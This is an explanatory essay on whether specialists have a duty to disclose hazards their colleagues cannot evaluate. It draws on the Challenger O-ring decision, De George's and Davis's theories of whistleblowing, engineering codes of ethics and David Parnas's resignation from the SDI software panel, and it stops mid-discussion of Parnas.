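# Whistleblowing and the duty to disclose a safety hazard that colleagues cannot understand

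## What whistleblowing is, and what changes when colleagues cannot follow the warning

Whistleblowing is when a current or former member of an organisation goes outside the normal chain of work to report a danger or wrong in it to someone able to act. The report can be internal, to someone such as a senior manager, a hotline or the board, or external, to a regulator, a legislator, an outside evaluator or the press. Most writing on the subject is about people who discover fraud, corruption or abuse. The case is harder when a specialist sees a danger that colleagues cannot see because they lack the knowledge to check the claim themselves. This expertise gap complicates the usual questions of whether a person should speak, to whom, and on what evidence.

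Writers disagree on how to define whistleblowing. Hersh (2002), in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors*, described some consensus on the main features but a dispute over whether a report must go outside the organisation to count. In *Organizational dissidence*, Near and Miceli (1985) gave management research a definition that includes any recipient who may be able to act. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes this definition alongside another that describes whistleblowing as a moral protest outside the normal channels. In Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, the recipient can be internal or external, as long as the whistleblower is not authorised to contact them. This last condition is useful because it excludes an engineer who tells a manager about a fault as part of the job, but includes one who goes over that manager's head to the board.

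These definitions mostly assume that the whistleblower has found wrongdoing, meaning that somebody has broken a legal or moral rule. Near and Miceli built their model around members who believe they have evidence of wrongdoing. But a machine can be dangerous even if everyone who built it followed the rules. A listener can check a report of wrongdoing by comparing what someone did with what the rule requires, whereas checking a report of a hazard means judging a prediction, and there may be no conclusive proof until the accident happens. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by the count in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), signed an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them are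 not yet regulated.

People also tend to confuse three moral verdicts about a report. It may be permitted, in which case the specialist does no wrong either by making it or by staying silent. It may be required, in which case staying silent is wrong. Or it may be supererogatory, meaning admirable but beyond duty. *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022) explains why choosing among these is difficult. Many people think whistleblowing is at least *pro tanto* wrong (wrong unless something outweighs it), so even permission needs an argument. And employers so often demote, bully or dismiss those who report that it can seem too much to demand of anyone.

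### The Challenger teleconference

The best-documented case of a specialist's warning that failed is from the evening of 27 January 1986, the day before the space shuttle Challenger launched. Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint between segments to hold in the hot gas. At ignition, the pressure bent the joint and widened the gap the rings had to fill. The gap reached its full width in about six tenths of a second, so a ring that sprang back slowly might not seal it.

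Roger Boisjoly, an engineer on Thiokol's seal task force, had inspected the boosters from a flight of January 1985, which launched with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest until then. Hot gas had got past the primary ring, and he found coal-black grease between the rings, over an arc of 80 degrees on one booster and 110 on the other. Thiokol then ran bench tests in which engineers squeezed a piece of O-ring between metal surfaces and drew them apart at roughly the rate of the real joint. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the rubber kept contact with the metal at 100°F and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that a failure of this kind in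 one of the joints between segments could kill people.

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site was forecast to fall far below freezing overnight and to be about 26°F at the planned launch time. They asked to talk to NASA. After a first call at 5:45 p.m., two managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center understood the company differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was raising questions that needed looking into.

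The main call, which was audio only, began at about 8:45 p.m. and joined 34 people at three sites, according to TU Delft's *The Challenger launch decision*. They had fourteen faxed charts, which Boisjoly, in *Telecon Meeting*, recalled the engineers had less than an hour to prepare. The engineers' argument was about timing. If the primary ring failed in the first 170 milliseconds, the secondary would very probably hold. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds the odds got worse, and after that the joint had opened so far that the secondary would probably not seal. Cold made the rubber harder and the grease thicker, which would slow the primary ring and delay its sealing towards the point where the secondary was unlikely to work as a backup.

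NASA's people asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He told the Presidential Commission that he could not, and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Someone on the line pointed out that soot had also passed a seal on an October 1985 flight, at 75°F, which suggested that temperature was not what mattered. Boisjoly answered that he had looked at the hardware and the damage on the cold flight was much worse. When he was asked again for data, he had none beyond the charts, though he and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying to get more since October. Lund closed the presentation with Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

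Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, replied that nothing in the data changed NASA's existing grounds for flying. He objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that under such a rule NASA might have to wait until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. NASA officials later explained that the data "didn't hold together", the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Their explanation had some merit. Even Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site and an opponent of the launch, told the Presidential Commission that the data were "not totally conclusive", though he said they did show "things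 going in the wrong direction".

Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the booster programme, then asked for five minutes off the line. The break lasted about thirty. Thompson went up to the managers and sketched the joint again on a pad, but gave up when he saw that he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the blackened grease and could not persuade them either. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers. They reasoned that an O-ring could lose three times as much material as the cold flight had eroded and still seal, and that if the primary ring did fail, the secondary would hold. Boisjoly objected afterwards that the erosion margin did not address the engineers'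 concern that night, which was that a cold ring might not seal at all before the gas destroyed it.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald, who was with the NASA managers at the launch site, kept arguing after the call, and they told him it was not his concern. Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager one level above them, about the weather facing the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings.

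Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning. The air temperature was 36°F, fifteen degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and the coldest part of the joint that failed was at an estimated 28°F. Cameras recorded smoke at that joint within the first second and flame at about 58 seconds. The vehicle broke apart at 73 seconds, and all seven crew members died. The Presidential Commission concluded that the pressure seal in the joint had failed.

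By the definition above, nobody blew the whistle on 27 January. The engineers warned their own managers and their customer, in a meeting held for that purpose. McDonald went outside the normal chain after the accident, when he alerted the Commission to the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center. There was also no obvious wrong to report that night. Mulloy testified that he had no need to tell Aldrich about Thiokol's worry, because it involved no breach of a launch criterion and required no waiver. McDonald, however, thought the launch fell outside the temperatures for which NASA had qualified the motor.

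In an essay that TU Delft reprints, the law professor Steven Goldberg imagines Boisjoly doing more to stop the launch by calling the press or NASA's leaders at midnight. Boisjoly had testified that there was no point in going further, because managers have the right to hear an engineer and then decide. Goldberg calls this attitude separatism, meaning that experts supply the facts and managers make the value judgements. He thought the record was not enough to say whether the calls would have been justified. It is unclear whether Boisjoly believed that managers had improperly ignored the engineering argument or had merely weighed the risk differently, and to what extent he knew that the warning had gone no higher. A call to NASA might have worked. The launch director and the head of Marshall both told the Commission that they would have opposed the launch if they had known what came out in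 the hearings, although people say such things more readily after a crew has died.

### Why colleagues may not follow a warning

"They did not understand" can mean several things, and the teleconference has an example of nearly all of them.

Lack of skill, the most obvious reason colleagues cannot follow a warning, explains rather little here. The people at Marshall included specialists in propulsion and materials, who asked technical questions for more than two hours. The gap was between engineers who had studied the joint and Boisjoly, who had also seen the hardware recovered from the cold flight. His own knowledge had limits too, since the Presidential Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed. Where lack of skill is the obstacle, a better explanation can often overcome it. Boisjoly gave the Commission a good one, comparing a cold O-ring in the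 joint to a brick, rather than a sponge, being shoved into a crack.

Colleagues may have the skill to understand a warning but lack the data. Sometimes the data exist but nobody has put them together. Neither organisation had compared O-ring damage with temperature across the whole flight history. The Commission thought a careful analysis would have revealed the link, though whether a better chart would have changed the decision is still disputed. Sometimes the data exist but have not reached the right person, as with Aldrich, and telling that person is enough. In other cases the data do not exist. Nobody on the call knew how a full-size joint would behave at 28°F, and finding out would have required a test, not a clearer explanation.

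A third obstacle arises when the evidence is a judgement that is hard to write down. Boisjoly's confidence came largely from having seen the hardware in person. From the "jet black" colour he observed, an experienced engineer could infer a good deal about how much gas had passed, but colleagues reading a fax got only an arc length and an adjective. Explanation helps a little in such cases, but it probably helps more to show colleagues the object or give them some other reason to trust the person who has seen it.

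When colleagues cannot follow a warning, there may be no test that both sides accept. NASA had no launch criterion for the temperature of the joint. Managers cited cold-gas tests in which the seal had not leaked at 30°F. Boisjoly replied that the test rig was a solid block of metal, which could not flex as the real joint did. When people cannot agree on what would show the danger, the outcome depends on the burden of proof, the rule for who must convince whom. Normally a contractor had to show NASA that a motor was safe to fly. Lund told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol slipped that evening into trying to prove that the motor would fail, and that "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that all the joints would fail, since five of them held. Under the usual rule the shuttle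 stays on the ground if the data are inconclusive, but under the reversed rule it launches, however well the engineers explain the danger, so people have to set the rule beforehand and keep to it.

A second warning, a few hours later, shows how hard this is for the listener. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA on the morning of the launch that it could not assure a safe flight, because nobody had ever launched with so much ice on the pad. NASA's managers did not take this as a recommendation against launch, and the Commission also found Rockwell's position ambiguous. The ice played no part in the accident. Before lift-off, though, the two warnings were much alike, since in each a contractor said that conditions were outside past experience and that it could not put a number on the risk. A manager could tell little from the wording about which warning described a real danger and which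 was a false alarm (a sincere warning about a hazard that is absent or much smaller than claimed).

Finally, colleagues may fail to understand a warning because they have a motive not to. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference, and Mulloy pointed out that Thiokol itself had asked for the break. The Commission's reading seems more likely, because the managers came back with no new measurements. But a specialist who has failed to persuade colleagues will be tempted to blame motive first, and motive does not explain everyone's response here. During the break, Hardy went over the data with several advisers at Marshall, and none of them read it differently. When colleagues do have such a motive, explaining the hazard to them is almost useless. Whistleblowing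 starts when the warning has to go to someone who does not share their interest.

There are four main views on whether a specialist whose colleagues cannot follow a warning has a duty to make it public. The first, a demanding version of what Oxford University Press calls the harm-preventing view, is that the duty arises only when the specialist has evidence that would convince an impartial outsider. The second, which derives from the philosopher Michael Davis's work, is that the duty comes from the specialist's own part in the work, whether or not speaking would prevent the harm. The third is that an expert who stands alone should treat the disagreement of competent colleagues as a reason to hold back. The fourth is that the main duty falls on the organisation, which must have a way to consider warnings that most of its members cannot check.

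## The view that a duty to go public requires evidence that would convince an outsider

In 1981 the philosopher Richard De George published a paper on the engineers behind the Ford Pinto, a small American car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Ford had seen the weakness in crash tests and estimated that repairs would cost a few dollars a car. De George concluded that the engineers had no duty to tell the public. He argued that engineers in a large company must do their jobs well and report what they learn about safety to management, but need not insist that management accept their view, partly because the trade-off between safety and cost is not an engineering question.

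De George thought that going public was sometimes permissible and, more rarely, obligatory. *DeGeorge's Conditions* (Lee, 2006) quotes his test. Engineers may go public about a product's safety if the harm is serious and considerable, they have told their superiors, and, having got no satisfaction, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors. For a duty to go public, De George added two conditions. Engineers must have "documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that they are right and the company's policy is wrong, and they must have "strong evidence" that publicity will prevent the harm.

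De George's textbook *Business Ethics* softened the last two conditions. In the version in LLRX's *Whistleblowers are the conscience of society* (2023), the employee needs only access to the documents and "good reason to believe" that going public will work. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, a teaching page that follows the 1990 edition, gives the last condition as a reasonable chance of success. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* also relaxes the third condition, requiring the employee to go through internal channels only as far as the danger makes reasonable. The softer wording matters because hardly anyone has strong evidence in advance that a disclosure will succeed.

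The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* treats De George's five conditions as the standard framework in business ethics, but summaries of them often lose the distinction between when employees may go public and when they must. Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle?* (2024), for instance, lists all five as criteria for when whistleblowing is permitted, which would make it wrong for an employee who cannot prove a danger to mention it outside the company. But De George wrote that engineers may go public "if" the first three conditions hold, which leaves open that they may in other cases too. He wrote that the last two "have to be fulfilled" before engineers have any duty to do so.

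### Why the duty should wait for evidence

De George's main reason was that morality should not demand heroism. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) cites him for the view that people should build organisations that make ethical behaviour easier instead of expecting engineers and managers to be "moral heroes". An engineer who goes public may lose a job or a career, and unless the evidence is good and publicity is likely to work, the product stays on sale anyway. *NASA Virtue Ethics* also reports the opposite view, that large organisations already spread responsibility so thinly that individuals need to be held to more of it. This is a good argument against staying silent at work, but De George already held that engineers must tell management what they find.

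The condition also offers some protection to the accused. A public claim that a product kills people does immediate damage, whether or not it is true, and may harm colleagues who did nothing wrong. If the claim is highly technical, the company will struggle to rebut it convincingly, because the only people who understand it well enough are its own employees. Documents give people outside the company a way to check the claim.

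Some warnings are false alarms, like Rockwell's about the ice on the launch pad. Editors and regulators would receive many more warnings, and would probably learn to discount them, if everyone with a sincere worry had a duty to take it to the newspapers.

These last two arguments support De George's evidence condition less than they seem to, because it limits only the duty to go public. An engineer who satisfies the first three conditions is still permitted to go to the press with nothing on paper, so the condition gives the accused company no extra protection. At most, it stops people with weak evidence from feeling obliged to speak. Anyone who mainly wants to protect the accused should make evidence a condition of permission, as Ethics Sage does. The argument from heroism is the one that supports requiring evidence only for the duty, as De George does.

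Gene James, the philosopher who wrote *Whistleblowing: Its Nature and Justification* (1980), objected that De George's conditions are too demanding. The objection is strongest against the last two conditions. The proof that would convince an outsider is often in files the employee cannot open, and she has to decide before anyone can know whether a disclosure will work. Requiring proof also rewards a lack of curiosity, since an engineer who avoids looking at the test results never acquires the duty. *Small Time Whistleblower* (2016), a blog by a self-described whistleblower, complains that it is far easier for ethicists on the sidelines to announce a duty than for the person concerned to know what to do.

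De George kept the conditions because he thought that nobody has a duty to run a serious personal risk without a fair prospect of achieving something, and that an accusation without evidence has little prospect of achieving anything. His conditions leave people free to do more than duty requires. *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991), a review of the dispute, argues that James and other critics misread him. It finds a different, logical problem in his account but defends its spirit, arguing that applied philosophy can seldom give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. That seems fair, since De George himself called the test a rule of thumb. The word "accessible" in the later wording also resolves much of the problem of the incurious engineer, who could have looked for the evidence.

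The engineering profession has sometimes set a stricter duty. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a case in which an assembly had failed its final tests and might endanger the public if it went into operation. The board held that an engineer who has protested to superiors "cannot ethically stop there" if he knows that they have ignored the protest and that the danger continues. It did not require documents that would persuade a stranger, but it did require the engineer to know of the danger. When colleagues cannot follow a warning, they dispute whether the engineer knows this or merely believes it.

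### When only one person can read the evidence

An outsider can judge some evidence without training. *Exercise Resources*, from ComputingCases.org, has students apply De George's conditions to Margaret Goodearl, a supervisor at Hughes Aircraft who reported that colleagues were falsifying tests on microchips for the military. A reader doesn't need to know how a chip works to understand that someone recorded a pass for a test nobody ran.

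A hazard that takes years of training to recognise is different, because even complete documents may mean nothing to an outsider. The best evidence may also be a judgement that was never written down, like Boisjoly's about the blackened grease. The more specialised the knowledge, the fewer people any document could convince, and the weaker the duty becomes under De George's fourth condition. The one person who understands the danger would then have the weakest obligation to tell outsiders.

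A defender of De George could accept this result and argue that if nobody outside can understand the warning, publicity will not prevent the harm and the specialist would give up a career for nothing. That argument supports the fifth condition, about success, but does not show that the fourth is needed. It also holds only if a warning can work only by convincing people, but a regulator can order a test or postpone a launch by a day while still unsure who is right.

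Much depends on who the "reasonable, impartial observer" is. If it is an ordinary member of the public reading the documents alone, the condition rules out a duty in almost every technical case. It might instead be someone like a judge, without the training but with time to question experts on both sides. This is more generous to the specialist, though there may be no second expert to question. (A related test in US law, which the Department of Justice's *White v. Lachance* describes, gives its observer the essential facts that the employee knew.)

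One repair is to give the imagined observer the same training as the specialist. The specialist then has a duty to go public even when the evidence is too technical for the public to understand, provided it is sound. But this test is hard to use. Real colleagues with the same training may disagree, and the specialist can always attribute this to their loyalty to the company. The specialist must therefore imagine an impartial peer, and will tend to imagine one who agrees, so the test may require little more than sincerity, though it was meant to require more. Whoever receives the warning also still cannot check it.

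A second repair keeps the ordinary observer but requires only enough evidence to convince them that somebody competent should investigate. NSPE's ethics board took a similar position in a case about an engineer testifying as an expert witness. The board said that if the engineer believed in good faith that a company's products raised safety concerns, the engineer should take the matter to the appropriate authorities for review, investigation and analysis.

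Part of the case for requiring less evidence is arithmetic. Suppose that a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units, halting the product a loss of 300, and an investigation a loss of 10. Suppose also that the investigation has an even chance of finding the danger if it is real. Halting the product immediately is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 30%. An investigation that finds the danger saves 700 units, the 1,000 lost in a disaster minus the 300 lost by halting. Since it finds a real danger half the time, it is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above about 3%. A specialist who puts the risk at 10% and cannot prove it has good reason to ask for an investigation, but not for a halt.

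On the same figures, about 97 in 100 of the warnings that barely meet the 3% threshold will be false alarms. Each false alarm brings the accused company suspicion and inconvenience, and the authority has to pay for staff who can understand the subject. The repair also changes the duty, because it supports a report to a body with the power and skill to investigate, which is far short of telling the press. It gives no guidance where no such body exists, and such a report may come too late when the danger is hours away.

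The evidence a specialist needs should arguably depend on the step they are considering. In Case 82-5, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) cited an earlier ruling that engineers who believed a product was unsafe were justified in refusing to work on it as long as they held that view, although they would probably lose their jobs. They did not need to convince an outsider. Refusing to work involves no public accusation, but it does not protect anyone if the company gives the work to someone else.

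### Boisjoly and the five conditions

On the night before the launch, Boisjoly clearly met the 1990 version of the first condition, serious harm, which requires only a substantial threat of harm, because a joint failure could kill the crew. It is less clear that he met De George's original version, which refers to the harm that a product "will" do, since Boisjoly said only that cold made failure more likely.

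Boisjoly also meets the second condition, since he had told his superiors in writing and again during the teleconference.

The third condition is harder, because Boisjoly had argued with the managers who made the decision but had not gone to Thiokol's board. He had little more than twelve hours between the end of the call and lift-off, most of them at night, so TU Delft's version of the condition would excuse him. He could have gone to the board in the six months after his letter to Lund, but during that time Thiokol had a task force working on the seals, however slowly. He was on it, so he could not easily have said that the company was doing nothing. De George's wording also covers only channels inside the engineer's own corporation, and Arnold Aldrich, the person whom a further warning might have helped most, worked for the customer.

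Hindsight makes it hard to judge whether Boisjoly met the fourth condition, evidence. *Engineering practice and engineering ethics* describes it as part of engineering folklore that the engineers had identified the danger and failed to persuade NASA. The folklore makes their evidence sound better than it was. An ordinary observer could have made little of Boisjoly's photographs and charts. Hardy and his advisers at Marshall had the training to understand them and were not convinced, although they were hardly impartial, since they worked for the agency that wanted to launch. The later wording, which allows for accessible evidence, helps Boisjoly somewhat because the flight records already existed, though nobody had yet compared them and he could not have known what a comparison would show. If the evidence only had to justify an investigation, he would easily meet the condition, because the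 bench tests alone were ample reason to wait and test the joint in the cold.

The fifth condition concerns whether going public would have worked, and Boisjoly had no strong evidence that it would. A reporter would have had to believe him at midnight and get someone at NASA to act before morning. A call to NASA's leaders had a better chance, although he could not have known how they would respond. Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7* concludes that he could do nothing effective without breaking what he saw as his obligations to his employer, but that describes the limits he set himself, not whether a call would have succeeded. He also risked his job, and Texas A&M University (2017) reminds students that he had a family to support and, at his age, slim prospects of finding another. With seven lives at stake, though, even a modest chance of stopping the launch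 would have been worth a large personal loss, so he comes much closer to meeting the softer version of the condition.

Boisjoly therefore had no duty to go public under De George's original test. If the evidence needed only to justify an investigation, and a reasonable chance of success was enough, there is a good case that he should have called someone senior at NASA, but not much of a case that he should have called the press. He did speak out after the accident, and Santa Clara University reports that people at Thiokol treated him as a traitor and that the company eventually put him on permanent leave. Because the crew were already dead, any duty he had to testify cannot have been a duty to prevent their deaths. This difficulty led Michael Davis to look for another source of the duty.

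## The view that the duty comes from one's own part in the work

An engineer who designed a dangerous machine helps cause the harm it does, whereas a stranger who learns of the danger can at most help prevent it. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) based the duty to speak on this difference. He argued that the standard theory, whose best-known version is De George's set of conditions, conflicts with the facts about whistleblowers too often for the conflicts to count as exceptions.

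Davis called these conflicts paradoxes. The paradox of burden is that, by the standard theory's reasoning, whistleblowing would hardly ever be a duty. The theory treats the whistleblower as a good Samaritan, a passer-by who can save someone else from harm. People normally owe strangers help only when the burden of helping is small, and whistleblowing can end a career. The paradox of missing harm is that many well-known whistleblowers exposed waste, deception or injustice and were not trying to prevent an injury. Boisjoly's testimony to the Presidential Commission is an example. The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent much harm, so if they need good reason to expect success before they speak, past cases provide little.

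Davis proposed replacing the duty to prevent harm with a duty not to take part in a wrong. On his account, people must make public what they know from their work for an organisation they joined voluntarily if they believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and that their own work will contribute to the wrong if they stay silent. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

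This view accounts for the burden because people are usually morally required to bear more to avoid doing wrong than to stop others from doing it. A driver must refuse to help with a robbery even if he would lose his job, though nobody expects him to tackle robbers in the street. The view also addresses the other two paradoxes, since an act can be wrong without injuring anyone, and a person can stop contributing to a wrong even if the organisation continues it.

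Davis's conditions require the specialist's belief to be justified by the evidence the specialist has, which could include the look of blackened grease on a joint. They do not require the specialist to convince an outsider. The only person who can understand a danger has the weakest duty under De George's evidence condition but may well have the strongest under Davis's conditions, because someone who alone understands a part of a machine has often helped to build it.

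It is less clear what counts as contributing. Boisjoly had argued against the launch, so arguably he contributed nothing to it. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, describes two grounds for holding people complicit that do not depend on tracing what they caused. One, from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, is their intention to take part in something the group does together. The other, Pauer-Studer's own, is their professional role, which may depend on the principles that make up the organisation. Either would cover an engineer whose own work was blameless, but might also cover thousands of employees who know nothing about the hazard. Davis's duty is narrower because it requires people to believe that their own work contributes.

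### When the belief is justified but false

Suppose two engineers at different companies have equally good evidence that a valve will burst. One is right, and the other has been misled by a coincidence in the test results. Under Davis's conditions, only the first has a duty to speak, but neither can tell which one she is, so the truth condition cannot help either of them decide. If the mistaken engineer speaks, she may damage an innocent company, and Davis's conditions do not settle whether she acted rightly or acted wrongly with a good excuse.

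Without the truth condition, both engineers would have the same duty. But people with good enough evidence of a hazard that did not exist would then have a duty to raise a false alarm, and colleagues who could not check the evidence would have no easy way to tell these alarms from real warnings. One could instead say that what the engineer ought to have done depends on whether the hazard was real, and that whether anyone may blame her depends on her evidence. That seems right in hindsight, but when she is deciding whether to speak, she can still only follow her evidence.

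Part of the problem disappears for hazards if the wrong is exposing people to an unreasonable risk. A company that flies a crew on a seal it has good reason to distrust does wrong even if the crew lands safely, so an engineer who reports it is not mistaken merely because the seal held. Rockwell's warning about ice might also be correct in this sense, even though the ice did no damage. But people then have to agree on how much risk is reasonable, and at Thiokol the managers and engineers did not.

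### Kline's defence of the older account

The philosopher A. David Kline replied in 2006 that Davis's paradoxes came from misunderstanding the standard theory or misreading its model cases, including Challenger and the Ford Pinto. Much of his reply is right. De George required likely success for a duty to blow the whistle but not for permission, so a long record of failed whistleblowing doesn't contradict him. He had also already made the duty rare because of the heavy burden on whistleblowers. It also isn't clear that Boisjoly's testimony involved no harm to prevent, because the shuttle might fly again and later crews had an interest in how managers had overruled the engineers.

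Davis's best reply is to remove the future harm from the example. If NASA had scrapped the shuttle after the accident, Boisjoly would still seem to have owed the Commission a full account. Kline could answer that any honest witness owes this, whatever their part in the work, so Challenger is not a very good test.

A better example is an engineer who certifies a component and later learns that her employer invented the test results. The company has withdrawn the component but still shows her certificate to a regulator as proof of its good record. Nobody will be injured, and she may have little chance of being believed. She still has a strong reason to correct the record, because the company is using her signature to deceive the regulator. Complicity explains this duty better than preventing harm does.

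An engineer may discover a fatal fault in a product that another team built. Davis's conditions give her no duty to disclose it because she had no part in the work, even though people could die if she stays silent. It would be odd if she could ignore the fault for that reason. Preventing harm and avoiding complicity are probably separate grounds for a duty, and a specialist may have either or both. Kline thought the contrast with Davis's theory was useful because it helped people understand the older theory.

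### The duty as part of holding an office

The political philosophers Ceva and Bocchiola (2018), in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, give a different account of why membership matters. They argue that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent may be praiseworthy but is not a duty, and that it becomes one as part of an organisation's practices of public accountability, in which officeholders answer to one another for what they do.

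Ceva and Mokrosinska (2022), in *Failing Institutions, Whistle-Blowing, and the Role of the News Media*, describe an institution as a system of roles that depend on one another. Each role gives its holder certain powers under a mandate, which sets what the powers are for and how they may be used. They argue that everyone in the institution has a duty to keep to their own mandate and, because one person's failure threatens their shared work, to call each other to account when something goes wrong and help correct it. For instance, an academic who suspects a colleague of plagiarism may ask for an explanation, and the colleague has to give one, even if the academic did not work on the paper.

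This second duty requires action only when someone happens to be in a position to learn of a failure. It is also *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. For example, someone might delay a disclosure that would put a person's life at risk.

An attraction of this account is that a specialist whose colleagues cannot follow the warning does not have to prove that the hazard exists before asking managers how they reached their decision. The specialist may have been right to ask even if they turn out to be wrong about the hazard. At Thiokol, an engineer could have asked why four managers decided without the engineers. Someone who learned of the later conversation with Aldrich could have asked why Mulloy and Reinartz mentioned the recovery ships but not the O-rings. A listener could judge the answers without knowing anything about rubber.

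The account works less well when everyone has kept to their mandate. Mulloy's answer to the question about Aldrich was that nobody had breached a launch criterion. Ceva and Mokrosinska allow that members may push to reform an institution that falls short of its own ideals, and an engineer could say that NASA's rules fell short of its ideal of safe flight. But the engineer would then have to show that the rules left out a real danger, which again means convincing people who cannot see it.

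Power also varies with position. A junior engineer and a vice president may both have a duty to demand answers, but only the vice president can expect to get them. *Why Would I Be a Whistleblower?* (2020), a review essay, adds that philosophers need to pay more attention to loyalty, changing technology and special settings such as national security.

Ceva and Mokrosinska also assign duties to the people who receive a report. They argue that members of a well-ordered society depend on one another's institutions much as colleagues depend on one another's work. An authority, a campaign group or a newspaper that learns of a failure should therefore help start correcting it. On this view, a regulator who cannot understand a warning does not fulfil this duty merely by saying so.

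In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), Ceva and Bocchiola suggest using this account alongside the older view of whistleblowing as an individual's last resort. A specialist could then raise a concern as an ordinary part of the job and go outside the organisation only if it failed to answer.

### What professional codes require

Clients rely on engineers because they cannot check the work themselves. This gives engineers a reason to accept special duties, some of which professional bodies have written into codes. These bodies include NSPE, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), IEEE for electrical engineers and others, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) for computing professionals. Another is the Engineering Council, which keeps the UK's national register of engineers.

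| Body | Operative words on a danger or an overruled judgement | Whom the code binds |
|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate" | Members |
| ASCE | "present clearly and promptly the consequences" to clients and employers | Members |
| IEEE | "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment" | Members |
| ACM | "report any signs of system risks that might result in harm" | Members |
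| Engineering Council | "draw attention to hazards" | Registered engineers, through their institutions' codes |

NSPE gives the clearest instruction to an engineer whose judgement has been overruled, because it requires a report to someone besides the employer or client where appropriate. But this rule applies when the circumstances "endanger life or property", and it does not cover what an engineer should do if colleagues dispute the danger. ASCE's rule on overruled judgements mentions only the client and employer, though another of its rules requires members to report misconduct to the authorities when public safety requires it. IEEE's wording does not specify who should be told.

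ACM's 2018 code is more explicit about the risk of error. If leaders do not act on a danger, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", so members should first assess the situation carefully. An older code for software engineers, which ACM wrote with the IEEE Computer Society, requires them to disclose dangers they "reasonably believe" to be associated with software. Unlike Davis's conditions, this wording covers a justified belief that turns out to be false. None of these bodies requires members to have evidence that would convince an outsider.

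The sanctions differ more than the wording. US states license professional engineers, and many state boards have a rule much like NSPE's, based on a model from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying. A board can suspend or revoke the licence of an engineer who breaks its rules. But most states let manufacturers employ unlicensed engineers, so these rules don't cover many of the people who design cars and rockets. NSPE, ASCE, IEEE and ACM can do little more than discipline or expel a member. In the UK, an institution can remove someone from the Engineering Council's register. That person loses a title such as Chartered Engineer, but most engineering work there does not legally require the title.

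AI researchers generally have no licence to lose, because neither the US nor the UK requires one to train an AI model. The US National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013 but ended it in 2019 because few people took it. Researchers who join ACM or IEEE accept its code of ethics, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has adapted ACM's code for its members. Researchers who belong to none of these groups are bound only by law, contract and ordinary morality.

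*Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* compares the obligations of computing professionals to those of civil engineers. Even if the obligations are similar, a licensed civil engineer has an advantage in an argument with a manager. She can say that she might lose her licence if she signs the drawings, and that any other licensed engineer who signed them would face the same risk. An AI researcher who refuses to approve a model can rely only on the objection itself, which the manager may not understand.

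### David Parnas and the missile-defence software

Parnas was a computer scientist who treated a technical warning as a professional duty. In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, would use sensors and weapons, many of them in space, to destroy missiles in flight. In May 1985 its managers offered Parnas $1,000 a day to join a panel on the computing it would need. He resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter.

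In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), which reprints the essays, Parnas cited more than 20 years of his own research on software engineering, including over eight on real-time software for military aircraft. He did not oppose military work, and he said his conclusions did not rest on political judgements.

His argument started from a difference between software and most other engineering. Continuous functions describe many physical systems, so a small change in input produces a small change in the result. Engineers can therefore test such a system at some points and infer how it will behave between them. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and a small change in input can produce a completely different result. Computer chips also have many states, but designers build them from repeated small units that they can test exhaustively. Software has little such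 repetition, and programmers make it reliable largely by using it and correcting the errors they find.

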